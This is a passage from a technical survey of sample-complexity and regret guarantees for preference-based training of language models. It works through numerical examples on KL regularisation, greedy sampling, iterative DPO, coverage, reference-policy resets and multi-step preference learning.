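Both numbers also contain log N and, for rewards between 0 and B, a factor of e^B. D², a coverage coefficient for rewards, is the largest possible ratio of two candidate rewards' squared difference on a single response to their average squared difference under the reference policy. For a linear reward with d features, the best possible reference policy makes D² about d.

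Once every error is below β, the second-stage policy gives each response at least 1/e⁴ (about 1/55) of the probability that q gives it. Accuracy on second-stage data therefore carries over to J up to a constant factor. With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, each stage requires about 10,000 comparisons, ignoring the common factors. If coverage multiplied the whole bound, as it does in most earlier results, the total would be a million.

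This design also suits a developer who can hire labellers only twice. Its weakness is its dependence on D². If the reward of each response is a separate unknown, D² is about 1 divided by the smallest probability the reference policy gives any response. With the earlier SFT model, which gave the good response once in 10,000 samples, the first stage would need about a million comparisons at β = 0.1.

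### Logarithmic regret and the eluder dimension

Losses of order 1/t in each round t add up to order log T over T rounds, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T grows like log T. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) achieve this logarithmic regret without any condition on the reference policy's coverage, but they use an exploration bonus, which raises each fitted reward enough that, with high probability, no estimate is below the true reward.

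The squared-error bound depends on a policy q that the learner cannot identify. Optimism removes this dependence because, when no reward is underestimated, the same bound holds with the current policy in place of q. The current policy also generates the data, so each round either adds little regret or produces useful information.

To add up the rounds, the proof needs a limit on how often the learner can meet a response about which it has little information. The eluder dimension provides this limit. For a new pair of responses in round t, define the surprise as the maximum, over all pairs of candidate rewards R₁ and R₂, of

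(g₁ − g₂)² / ( λ + sum of (g₁ − g₂)² over the earlier pairs ),

capped at 1. Here g₁ and g₂ are the reward gaps that R₁ and R₂ predict for a pair, and λ is a small positive constant. Surprise is high when two candidates that agree on all the earlier pairs disagree on the new one. The eluder dimension is the largest total surprise that any sequence of T pairs can produce.

Suppose the reward has a single unknown weight between 0 and 1, every comparison tests it directly, and λ = 1. The surprises are then 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which sum to about 7.5 after 1,000 rounds. With 100 separate weights and a million rounds, the total is about 980. Similarly, a linear reward with d features has an eluder dimension of order d·log T.

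The eluder dimension can be far larger for less regular classes. Suppose there are a million responses, and each candidate reward gives 1 to one response and 0 to the others. Log N is only 14, but the eluder dimension is about a million, because seeing a reward of 0 on some responses doesn't determine the reward of a new one.

The resulting regret is of order d·log(NT)/β, where d is now the eluder dimension. Zhao and colleagues (2025) prove this for numerical rewards and mention the extension to comparisons only in a remark. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* gives a version for Bradley–Terry comparisons, which has the same order when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

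A second group, led by Qingyue Zhao, proved the offline counterpart in 2025. According to *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, a pessimistic learner needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons, and the data need to cover only the best policy.

### Why greedy sampling is enough

In each round of greedy sampling, the learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood and takes the optimal policy for that reward under the KL penalty. It then draws one response from this policy and the other from the reference policy. The method uses no bonus or confidence set, and *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves that it also gives logarithmic regret.

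The reason lies in the formula for the optimal policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor exp(r/β) lies between 1 and e^(1/β), and so does the normalising constant Z. Every candidate policy therefore gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its probability under the reference policy. The probabilities that any two candidates give a response differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β), so the average squared error under the unknown policy q is at most e^(2/β) times the average under whatever policy produced the data. The learner therefore no longer needs optimism to replace q.

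At β = 1, for example, a response that the reference policy produces once in 10,000 samples can appear at most about once in 3,700 under any candidate policy. The learner may badly misestimate its reward, but no candidate policy produces it often enough for the error to matter. A response with a reference probability of 10% never drops below 3.7%, so further labels can correct an early estimate that was wrong by chance.

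Without KL regularisation, a learner that maximises the fitted reward can put all its probability on a response that the data barely cover, as in Zhu and colleagues' four-response example. Every other response then has zero probability.

The protection weakens quickly as β falls. At β = 0.1, a candidate policy can multiply a probability by 22,000, which is enough to make the one-in-10,000 response the most likely. The proof still holds, but with a very large constant. The printed theorem has a factor of e^(1/β), but *When Greedy Sampling Explores* traces the constants through the proof and finds e^(2/β)/β for Bradley–Terry comparisons.

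Greedy sampling also works offline, where it means fitting the reward once and using the optimal policy for it. If both responses in every pair come from the reference policy, the number of comparisons is of order e^(2/β)·log(N/δ)/(βε). With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this is about 12,000 at β = 1 and 184,000 at β = 0.5, ignoring constants. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* describes the condition as single-policy coverage, like the one for the pessimistic learner. Here, however, the data must cover the reference policy, and the exponential factor accounts for the shift from that policy to the best one.

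### Doing without the eluder dimension

The first greedy bound still contained the eluder dimension, which is strange for an algorithm that hardly changes its sampling. The class with a million possible responses has an eluder dimension of a million. Suppose the reference policy gives each response with equal probability. At β = 1, even the optimal policy gives the one good response less than three times in a million, so a learner that ignores all its labels and keeps using the reference policy loses only about 0.0000007 per round.

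*When Greedy Sampling Explores*, released in September 2026, removes it. The proof is short enough to follow in full for numerical rewards:

1. The loss in round t is at most S_t/β, where S_t is the average squared error of the current estimate under the unknown policy q.
2. With high probability, the average squared errors of the current estimate under all the earlier policies add up to at most 72·log(2NT³/δ).
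3. Each earlier policy is within a factor of e^(2/β) of q. Averaging over the t − 1 earlier rounds therefore gives S_t ≤ 72·e^(2/β)·log(2NT³/δ)/(t − 1).
4. Adding up 1/(t − 1) over T rounds gives about log T.

The regret is therefore of order e^(2/β)·log T·log(NT/δ)/β, and the same order holds for Bradley–Terry comparisons. The eluder argument tracks the particular pairs the learner saw, so the reward estimate can always be wrong on a new response. This proof averages over all the responses that the earlier policies might have given. Since those policies resemble q, every earlier round provides some information about all the responses that matter in the current round.

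Greedy sampling has the smaller bound when e^(2/β)·log T is below the eluder dimension d, or equivalently when β is above about 2/log(d/log T). The optimistic algorithm also has a second bound, of order √(dT·log(NT)), that does not depend on β, so its regret is at most the smaller of the two. The next table sets the constants to 1 and assumes a million rounds (T), a million candidate rewards (N), and an eluder dimension of 980, as for 100 separate weights. The probabilities that two candidate policies give the same response differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β), so the loss β·KL(π̂ ‖ π\*) is at most 2 per round, and a bound above two million gives no information.

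| KL weight β | Greedy | Optimistic, logarithmic bound | Optimistic, √T bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,800 | 27,000 | 165,000 |
| 0.5 | 42,000 | 54,000 | 165,000 |
| 0.4 | 142,000 | 68,000 | 165,000 |
| 0.2 | 42 million | 135,000 | 165,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 trillion | 271,000 | 165,000 |

The greedy bound is smaller than the optimistic one only when β is above about 0.47. When β is below about 0.16, the older √T bound is smaller than both logarithmic bounds until T is much larger. The 0.47 threshold falls slowly as the reward class becomes more complex. With an eluder dimension of a million, it would be about 0.18, but at that β both logarithmic bounds exceed two million and are vacuous.

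These are upper bounds, so the table could exaggerate how badly greedy sampling does at small β. Some exponential growth in 1/β is real, however. Xie and colleagues proved a lower bound with a delay of ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds for online DPO, which also samples from its current optimum without a bonus. The exponent is 16 times smaller than in the greedy upper bound, and nobody has closed the gap. In a small simulation in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, greedy sampling is also ahead at large β and behind at small β.

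### Penalties other than KL

The squared-error argument needs a penalty that makes the optimal policy change smoothly with the reward, and some penalties other than KL also do this. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the fast rates to a family of penalties of the form E[f(z)]. Here z is the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, and the average is over responses from the reference policy π₀. Choosing f(z) = z·log z gives the usual KL divergence.

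Their theorems require the derivative of f to be invertible and undefined at z = 0, which ensures that the optimal policy never gives a response zero probability. This condition holds for the forward KL divergence (which swaps the two policies), the Jensen–Shannon divergence and a mixture of KL and χ² like the one in χPO, but not for the pure χ² penalty or total variation.

Wu and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for an optimistic algorithm. They also propose a sampling rule without an exploration bonus, which samples a response more often if its probability is more sensitive to small changes in its estimated reward. Under KL regularisation, this sensitivity is proportional to the response's probability, so the rule samples from the current policy. It also mixes in pairs with one response from a version of that policy tilted towards high rewards and one from a version tilted towards low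 rewards. They prove that this rule's shortfall is of order 1/T, but only in the limit of many samples.

The optimistic bound depends on f through a constant, the largest rate at which log z changes with the reward (in units of β). For KL this rate is always 1. For the mixture with f(z) = z·log z + (z − 1)² it is 1/(1 + 2z), which is below 1. For forward KL it is z, so the constant is the largest ratio that any candidate policy reaches. Wu and colleagues conclude that the mixture has a tighter bound than KL and forward KL a looser one, and in their simulations the mixture had a smaller shortfall than KL.

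But the shortfall under each penalty is measured from that penalty's own optimum. In the earlier example, the good response has reward 1 and a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, and β = 0.1. The optimal policy gives this response with probability 0.90 under forward KL, 0.69 under KL, and 0.0005 under the mixture. The mixture has the best constant because its optimum stays close to the reference policy, so there is little to learn. A smaller regret under one penalty than under another is therefore not evidence of a better model.

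### The target is the regularised optimum

The same caution applies to KL alone. In the example with two equally likely responses and a gap of 0.2, the optimal policy at β = 1 earns an expected reward 0.110 above that of the worse response, whereas always giving the better response would earn 0.2 above it. Collecting more comparisons does not remove this difference. The learner that overestimated the gap as 0.3 earned slightly more reward, 0.115, but lost 0.0012 in J.

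A developer who cares about reward can lower β to bring the regularised optimum closer to the highest reward, but this gives up the fast rate. Suppose the best response has a probability of p under the reference policy. Always giving it costs a penalty of β·log(1/p), so the optimal policy's expected reward is within that amount of the maximum. To end up within ε of the maximum, the developer can allow half of ε for this difference and half for learning. That means β = ε/(2·log(1/p)), and the formula log N/(βε), with ε/2 in place of ε, becomes

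4 · log(1/p) · log N / ε².

The old 1/ε² rate returns, with an extra factor of about 18 if p is 1 in 100. The greedy bound is much worse. For ε = 0.1 and the same p, β has to be about 0.011, which makes e^(2/β) about e^184.

The new results are consistent with the classical lower bounds of order √T and 1/ε² for learning to maximise reward, because they are for an easier, KL-regularised problem. That problem is the right one if the developer wants the policy to stay near the reference policy for its own sake, for example to preserve the variety of its answers. If the penalty only guards against errors in the reward model, closeness to the regularised optimum is weak evidence of quality.

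### Scoring only the top-ranked response

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* evaluates greedy learning with a different measure, temperature-zero regret. This is the difference in true reward between the best response and the response that the fitted reward scores highest. It doesn't take the policy's probabilities into account. The name refers to sampling temperature in language models. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely option.

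In the two-response example, an estimated gap of 0.3, 0.25 or 0.01 gives zero temperature-zero regret because the two responses are still ranked correctly. An estimate of −0.01 gives the full regret of 0.2, although the loss in J is only about 0.0055. Neither measure is stricter in every case. Temperature-zero regret can drop to exactly zero after a finite number of comparisons, while the loss in J keeps shrinking as the learner refines its probabilities.

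Greedy online RLHF provably has bounded total temperature-zero regret, however many rounds it runs. The corresponding result for a fixed dataset is the exponential bound described earlier. With n comparisons, the offline loss is at most a constant times e^(−cn), so about log(1/ε)/c comparisons are enough to reach a small loss ε.

Both results rest on two assumptions beyond realisability. First, the class of candidate rewards must be compact, so a finite number of rewards can approximate the whole class to any chosen accuracy. Second, under every candidate reward and for almost every prompt, the best response must beat all others by at least some fixed margin.

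Together, these assumptions imply that any candidate that picks the wrong response on a noticeable share of prompts also predicts the labels worse than the true reward does, by at least some γ₀ > 0 in average log loss. The learner picks such a candidate only if randomness in the labels masks this gap, and the probability of that falls exponentially with n.

The margin assumption is much stronger than it looks, because it must hold for every candidate reward, not just the true one. Suppose two linear rewards prefer different responses to the same prompt. As the weights move gradually from one to the other, the preferred response changes at some point, where two responses tie. Any class that contains all the intermediate weights therefore violates the assumption, including ordinary linear rewards and neural networks with continuously adjustable weights. The paper justifies the margin by arguing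 that people cannot reliably tell nearly equal responses apart. That is a reason not to worry about choosing wrongly between such responses, but the theorem requires that they not occur.

The constants are also loose. Suppose the two-response example allows reward gaps between 0.2 and 1 in either direction. The minimum difference γ₀ is then about 0.01, and the printed formula for c implies that the bound falls by a factor of e every 3.7 million comparisons. The probability that a majority vote is wrong falls by the same factor about every 400 pairs, even though half of those pairs contain the same response twice. For online learning, the constant also grows as e^(4/β) in this example, so the bound can be finite but enormous.

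The online result has two further limitations for a product. Temperature-zero regret does not count the randomised responses that labellers see during training, so users who do the labelling could receive poor answers throughout. Searching all possible texts for the highest-scoring one is also infeasible, and the usual approximation, best-of-n sampling, again depends on what the policy covers.

### RL-LOW and the role of the reward gap

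Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, also score only the chosen response, and they work out what the exponential rate depends on. They assume a linear reward with known features and a unique best response to each prompt under the true reward, but they assume no margin for the other candidates. They use no KL penalty, so the exponential rate does not come from regularisation.

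Their algorithm, RL-LOW (accepted at AAAI 2026), starts from the pairs that labellers compared. It converts each response's share of wins into a reward gap by taking log(share/(1 − share)), after limiting the share to the range that bounded rewards allow. To estimate the gap between two responses that nobody compared, it writes the difference in their features as a weighted sum of the differences for compared pairs, and adds up the estimated gaps with the same weights. Usually several sets of weights would do. RL-LOW picks the set that minimises

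V = sum of (weight² / the pair's share of the dataset),

which approximates the variance of the estimate, apart from a factor of 1/n. It then chooses the response whose estimated gap to every other response is at least zero.

A problem's difficulty, H, is the largest value of V/gap² over all prompts and all responses other than the best, where the gap is the difference in true reward between a response and the best one. For large enough n, the expected loss is at most exp(−n/(C·H)), where C depends only on the range of rewards.

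If a dataset consists entirely of comparisons between two responses, V is 1 and H is 1/gap², so a gap of 0.2 gives H = 25 and a gap of 0.01 gives H = 10,000. If labellers instead make half their comparisons between A and B and half between B and C, both weights are 1 and V is 1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4. Ranking A against C then takes four times as many comparisons as it would if labellers compared them directly. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the one informative pair appears only once, so H grows as fast as n and the bound never falls.

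Chen and Tan prove a matching lower bound. For each problem in a broad set covering every level of difficulty, there is a second problem, at most eight times as difficult, such that no algorithm can do better than exp(−n/(C′·H)) on both. A better algorithm could improve the constants, but not the dependence on H. They also add random noise to the shares of wins to protect the labellers' privacy, and show that with enough data this doesn't change the order of the exponent.

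RL-LOW also satisfies a worst-case bound of order 1/√n, which matters when the gap is small for the size of the dataset. For two responses with a small gap, the expected loss from a majority vote is at most gap × exp(−n·gap²/8). For a fixed n, this bound is largest when the gap is 2/√n, where it equals about 1.2/√n. With 10,000 comparisons, that gap is 0.02 and the loss is at most about 0.012. A developer will therefore see something closer to the square-root rate if their prompts have many pairs of nearly equal responses, and the exponential rate if the best responses are clearly better.

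In the theorem, n grows while each pair's share of the dataset stays fixed, so labellers compare the same two responses repeatedly. In language model datasets, most pairs receive a single label. The share of wins is then 0 or 1, and RL-LOW replaces it with the most extreme value allowed. If rewards range from −2 to 2, a true gap of 0.2 produces estimates of 4 or −4 that average 0.4, and adding more pairs of this kind does not correct the bias. Maximum likelihood, which Zhu and colleagues and the greedy algorithms use, pools single labels across pairs and does not have this problem.

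## Guarantees for repeated rounds of standard DPO

Developers who repeat DPO on fresh samples usually use a simpler method than the algorithms above, in which the current model generates both responses to each prompt and there is no exploration bonus. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a typical version that divides the prompts among the rounds, so three rounds on 60,000 prompts would use 20,000 each.

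Kim and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of standard DPO can converge quickly without deliberate exploration, because each round improves the data for the next, an effect they call coverage improvement.

### How one round helps the next

The proof covers policies of the form π_θ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(θ·φ(x, y)), where φ(x, y) is a vector of d known features with norm at most 1. The weight vector θ has norm at most R, as does θ\*, the weight vector of the optimal policy π\*. In this section, R bounds the weights, not the range of rewards. The true reward of a response is β·θ\*·φ(x, y) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

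Kim and colleagues define coverage in feature space. For each direction, they divide how much responses vary under π\* by how much they vary under the policy that produced the data. The coverage constant is the largest of these ratios. C(r) is the largest coverage constant among policies whose weights lie within distance r of θ\*. It equals 1 at r = 0 and never exceeds e^(2r), so policies with weights near θ\* have good coverage.

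The error after one round follows in four steps:

1. Maximum likelihood on n fresh pairs predicts win probabilities with a mean squared error of about d/n, averaged over pairs from the policy that produced them.
2. Dividing by the slope of σ converts this into an error in reward gaps, at the cost of a factor of e^(4βR).
3. When both responses come from the same policy, the mean squared error in the gap is twice the variance of the error in reward. The labels therefore pin down θ only in directions along which the sampled responses vary.
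4. The coverage constant carries this error over to π\*. The proof then needs a minimum variance λ of the features under π\* in every direction to turn it into a distance from θ\*.

If the policy that produced the batch was within r_k of θ\*, the new policy is within r_(k+1), where

r_(k+1)² = A · C(r_k) / (β²n).

A combines e^(4βR)/λ, a power of d, a logarithm and a numerical constant. Only C(r_k) changes between rounds of equal size. Reducing the distance reduces C, which reduces the distance further in the next round.

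For an example, set A to 1 and let C(r) = e^r, which is roughly how coverage grows in the hard cases that Kim and colleagues construct. A coverage constant of 1,000 at the start then means R = 6.9. They assume that β is about 1/R, here 0.145, which keeps the rewards bounded. With 4,000 comparisons per round, the formula gives:

| Round | Coverage constant of the policy that produced the batch | Distance from θ\* after the round |
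|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.45 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.12 |

By the fourth round, coverage is nearly perfect and the distance has settled near R/√n. Each update uses only the newest batch, so larger batches would reduce the distance further, but more rounds of the same size don't.

### The batch-size threshold

In the general theorem, the developer picks a factor ρ below 1. If every batch has at least about A·C(R)/ρ² comparisons, then with high probability the squared distance after K rounds is at most the larger of R²ρ^(2K) and a constant times A/(β²ρ²n). The first term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the second is a floor set by the batch size. The KL divergence from π\* is at most the squared distance. The example uses ρ = ½, which gives the 4,000.

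Below the threshold there is no guarantee. With batches of 500, the formula gives an upper bound of 9.8 on the distance after the first round, which is worse than the starting distance of 6.9. This doesn't prove that small batches fail, but it is easy to construct an example where they do.

Suppose the earlier SFT model, which gives a good response once in 10,000 samples, is trained with a reward gap of 1, β = 0.1 and batches of 1,000 pairs. Most batches contain only the bad response and so provide no information. When the good response appears, it usually appears once, and it loses that comparison 27% of the time. After a loss, DPO lowers its reward as far as the policy class allows. If the class allows gaps of up to 1 in either direction, the probability of the good response falls to about 5 in a billion, and a later batch has roughly one chance in 100,000 of containing it. The loop is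 then stuck, even though DPO fitted the data correctly. A much larger first batch would contain the good response many times, so one unlucky label would not matter.

So poor initial coverage still hurts the loop in the first batch, which is consistent with the long delays that Xie and colleagues proved for online DPO. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) also find in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* that repeated training stalls as the chance of sampling a good response goes to zero, although their model has only two responses.

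The threshold matters when a developer divides a fixed pool of prompts into batches. In the example, with one pair per prompt, 12,000 prompts are enough if split into three batches of 4,000, but not if split into twelve batches of 1,000.

### Compared with one large batch

Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound for learners that draw pairs only from the initial policy. Their proof uses a target policy that is close to uniform and an initial policy that strongly favours one response. If there are ten responses and the initial policy makes one of them 1,000 times as likely as each of the others, fewer than 2% of its pairs contain two different responses, compared with 90% for a uniform policy. Drawing more pairs does not make each pair more informative, because the learner always samples from the same policy.

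By the lower bound, such a learner needs at least on the order of C(R)/ε² comparisons to get within distance ε of θ\*. On-policy DPO needs batches of about R²/ε² or C(R), whichever is larger, and about log(R/ε) rounds. A refinement that varies the batch size during training needs only about C(R) + R²/ε² comparisons in total. The next table uses the same example and drops all constants, including A and the powers of d.

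| Distance ε | One batch from the initial policy | On-policy DPO, equal batches | On-policy DPO, varying batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 5,800 |
| 0.01 | 10 million | 3.1 million | 478,000 |

Kim and colleagues describe the difference as an exponential separation, and their introduction gives the on-policy total as C(R)·log(1/ε), which would be 2,300 and 4,600 comparisons for the two rows above. That total omits the R²/ε² term, which dominates in this example once ε is below about 0.22. Apart from logarithms, both kinds of learner need 100 times as much data for ten times the precision. Coverage multiplies 1/ε² offline, but on-policy it only adds a fixed number of comparisons. On-policy learning therefore reduces the data needed by a factor that approaches C(R)/R² as ε shrinks. That factor is about 21 here, and it can be far larger because C(R) can grow exponentially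 with R.

The varying schedule works because the batch size needed to shrink the distance by a fixed factor is proportional to C(r)/r². In the example, this is about 1,000 comparisons at the start, 90 when the distance is 2, and 5,300 when it is 0.1. The largest batches are therefore needed early, when coverage is bad, and at the end, when the developer wants precision. The proof requires coverage to grow faster than r² at large distances, as it does when growth is exponential.

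The loss in J is β times the KL divergence, so a distance of ε guarantees a loss of at most βε². A distance of 0.1 therefore guarantees a loss below 0.0015. For a loss of 0.01, a distance of 0.26 is enough, and the same formulas give about 14,500 comparisons for one batch and 3,300 for equal on-policy batches. The number of comparisons grows in inverse proportion to the target loss in J, as in the fast rates for greedy sampling.

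### A design that needs two rounds

If poor coverage in the first batch is the main problem, the developer can try to improve that batch. Kim and colleagues do this with a G-optimal design, a classical way of choosing experiments to make the worst prediction as accurate as possible. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that, for d features, there is a sampling distribution whose worst-case prediction variance, suitably scaled, is exactly d.

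Comparisons complicate this because they reveal only differences between responses to the same prompt. The method first finds, for each prompt, the best distribution over responses after subtracting their average features, and then finds how often to use each prompt. The resulting worst-case variance is at most d², and Kim and colleagues leave open whether d is achievable.

In each of two rounds, half the pairs come from this fixed design and half from the current policy. After the first round, the design pairs ensure that no estimated reward gap is badly wrong. The new policy is then within a constant factor of π\* on every response, so its coverage is good, and its samples make the second round's estimates precise. If β is about 1/R and ε is at most about 1/d, each round needs on the order of dR²/ε² comparisons, with no coverage constant and no minimum variance λ. Here ε measures error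 with each direction weighted by how much the features vary under π\*. The same weighting determines the loss in J for small errors.

By comparison, the batched algorithm of Xiong and colleagues needs on the order of d rounds and must recompute its exploring policy after each one.

The design saves labels but is hard to use for text, because it assumes that the learner can already list all possible responses. Computing the design means solving an optimisation problem over them for every prompt, and the learner must then generate the chosen responses. If the initial policy almost never generates these, finding them may take the very large number of samples in the lower bound of Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi.

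### Which reference policy to use in later rounds

After the first round, the developer can keep the original reference policy or reset it to the latest model. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes resetting as the usual choice in iterative DPO. Kim and colleagues keep the original because resets change the goal, as Xiong and colleagues also point out. If every round is solved exactly and the reference is reset each time, the policy after K rounds is

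π_K(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(K·r(x, y)/β),

which is the optimum for a KL weight of β/K. In the earlier toy case with β = 1, four rounds with resets give response B a probability of 0.86 instead of 0.23, and ten rounds give it 0.9996.

Resetting the reference also preserves mistakes because, as *TPMM-DPO* points out, a policy distorted by noisy labels becomes part of the next objective. With a fixed reference, a bad batch affects which responses the labeller sees next but doesn't change the target.

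Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, start from the same formula and recommend resets, because they want the highest expected reward and the growing exponent moves the policy towards it. They also prove that REINFORCE, which repeatedly moves the policy along the gradient of the objective, can be very slow with a fixed reference. In one problem, the initial policy gives the best response at least one time in six, yet REINFORCE needs a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε to come within ε of the highest reward. This happens even with exact gradients, and with any KL weight, including zero.

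This happens because the gradient moves a response's log-probability in proportion to how often the policy already gives it. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 1/6, a slightly worse one has reward 0.9 and probability 2/3, and a bad one has reward 0. The average reward is 0.77, and the gradient pushes the second-best response up more than twice as hard as the best. Average reward rises while the best response becomes rarer, which Huang, Jiang and colleagues call coverage collapse.

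They add that online DPO with a fixed reference is prone to the same collapse because it has the same optimum. A shared optimum alone doesn't establish this, since two methods can reach it by different routes. Whether collapse occurs seems to depend on how the developer trains on each batch. For the squared-loss version of DPO that they discuss, the gradient at the current policy, averaged over fresh pairs, is exactly proportional to the gradient of J. Taking one small step per batch therefore follows the same path as REINFORCE and collapses too. Kim and colleagues instead minimise the loss fully on each batch. For their policies this loss is convex, and with unlimited labels a single round would reach π\*. Their result therefore depends on the assumption of exact optimisation, and a developer who takes only a few gradient steps per batch falls somewhere between the two cases.

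With resets, Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that after T rounds the expected reward is within β·log(2C)/T of the maximum, where C is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the initial probability of a best response. For C = 6 and β = 1, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 250 rounds. On most prompts, every intermediate policy gives the best responses at least half as often as the initial policy did. But the theorem requires each round to end within a small KL divergence of that round's optimum, about 6 × 10⁻⁹ in this example. Their complete guarantees, which account for the sampling required, also assume that the learner receives numerical rewards instead of comparisons.

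Resetting the reference therefore makes sense for a developer who wants maximum reward and trusts the labels, but not for one who wants the KL-regularised optimum. Stopping after two or three rounds amounts to choosing a smaller β. For methods that learn from a reward model, Kim and colleagues describe a compromise in which the developer resets the reference but subtracts the reward already built into the current policy. In the exact case, this gives the same result as never resetting.

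*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) also finds a risk in aggressive resets for a related method, identity preference optimisation, which aims at a high win rate instead of fitting a Bradley–Terry reward. When each new policy strongly influences both the next samples and the next reference, the loop can collapse onto a few responses, even if the labellers' preferences are consistent. The loop converges when this influence is weaker, and a parallel analysis of DPO finds similar behaviour.

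### How much the assumptions carry

The constants dropped from the tables are huge. For ten responses with one feature each and a nearly uniform target, λ is about 0.1 and A in the printed theorem is about 2.8 million, before a logarithmic factor. Taken literally, the threshold in the example would be billions of comparisons for a choice among ten responses. The result helps explain why repeated DPO improves its own data, but developers can't use it to decide how many comparisons to collect in each batch.

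The minimum variance λ is an awkward requirement for preference training, because a good policy may rightly avoid some kinds of response altogether. With the earlier SFT model and β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives the good response 99.998% of the time. If the only feature indicates whether a response is the good one, its variance is about 0.00002, and the 1/λ factor raises the threshold nearly 50,000-fold. Most of that extra data would go towards measuring exactly how rare the bad response should be.

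The factor e^(4βR) makes bounded rewards matter as much here as in the earlier bounds. Kim and colleagues note that common values of β lie between 0.01 and 0.1. If βR is fixed at 1, R is between 10 and 100, and the worst case, e^R, is between about 22,000 and 10^43. The theorem is encouraging only if real coverage is far better than this worst case.

The labels must also be fresh draws from the true Bradley–Terry probabilities. An AI labeller that always picks the higher-reward response violates this. With a reward gap of 0.2, the higher-reward response should win 55% of the time, but this labeller picks it 100% of the time. DPO then infers the largest gap the policy class permits, and more rounds won't correct this error.

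Linear policies with frozen features are perhaps the biggest simplification, and a wrong policy class could do more harm over repeated rounds than on a fixed dataset. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO has unlimited Bradley–Terry labels and exact optimisation, but its policy class cannot represent the true reward. Depending on how often each pair of responses appears, DPO moves the policy in the right direction, in the wrong direction or not at all. Good coverage of every response does not prevent this. In repeated DPO the current policy determines how often each pair appears, so the solution DPO moves towards can change after every round.

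## Guarantees for multi-step tasks and for preferences that no reward explains

Most of the bounds so far assume that the whole task is one prompt and one response, which is not true of dialogues or agents. They also assume that a hidden reward explains the labels, but no reward can explain cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

### One label for a whole trajectory

Theorists model a multi-step task as a Markov decision process. In a dialogue, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the model's next message, and the next state adds that message and the user's reply. A trajectory is the record of all H steps. A labeller compares two trajectories, and under the Bradley–Terry model the probability that the labeller prefers one to the other depends on the difference in their total rewards.

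The learner now has to learn how users reply as well as what labellers prefer. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) points out that one bit per episode gives no direct information about which step deserves the credit, so the learner gets little help with either task.

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) gives an early regret bound that grows in proportion to the number of states when the dynamics are unknown. In a dialogue, each possible conversation is a state, so the bound is too large to be useful for text. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) replaces the number of states with eluder dimensions of the dynamics and the preferences, but its algorithm is too slow to run even when there are few states.

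### Interactions and human queries

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show that ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can do most of the work. They place an interface between the algorithm and the labellers, which keeps a set of candidate rewards consistent with the labels so far. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory, the interface does one of two things:

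- If all the candidates nearly agree on how much better the trajectory is than a fixed baseline trajectory, it returns that value and nobody labels anything.
- Otherwise, labellers compare the trajectory with the baseline many times. The interface converts the share of wins into a reward gap and drops the candidates that don't fit.

This separates the number of episodes run from the number of human queries, which one-step bounds usually merge. The algorithm needs as many episodes as it would with numerical rewards. The number of human queries is of order d²/(γ²g²), where d is the eluder dimension of the reward class, γ is the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward gaps, and g is the reward error that the algorithm tolerates.

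Suppose a task has 10 steps, 10,000 states and 10 actions. Labellers compare single steps, and each step has a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on 5 features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give 100 million episodes but only about 65,000 queries to come within 1 of the best total reward. The number of queries is smaller only because the reward depends on so few features. If every combination of state and action had its own unknown reward, the query bound would be far larger than the number of episodes.

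The 65,000 queries are also unusual as a dataset because they consist of about 5 pairs with 13,000 labels each. The theorem treats the labels for each pair as independent draws with the same probability, which is hard to arrange with people. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their extension to rankings, which assumes that one labeller would independently rank several copies of the same two items.

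When labellers compare whole trajectories, γ becomes a problem because 1/γ² grows quickly with the range of the total reward. If each of 10 steps can add up to 1 to the reward, the total ranges from 0 to 10 and 1/γ² is about 485 million. If the total stays between 0 and 1 however long the task is, 1/γ² is about 26. An agent judged on whether it finished the job is closer to the second case.

Learning multi-step tasks also requires some randomness in the labels. Suppose a cautious plan always earns 0.5, while a risky one earns 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The cautious plan is better on average. If the cautious plan earned 0.3 instead, the risky plan would be better, but a labeller who always picks the higher-reward trajectory would give the same labels in both cases. Under Bradley–Terry, the share of wins depends on the size of the reward gap, so the labels distinguish the two cases.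 Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify from noiseless labels, or when σ is unknown.

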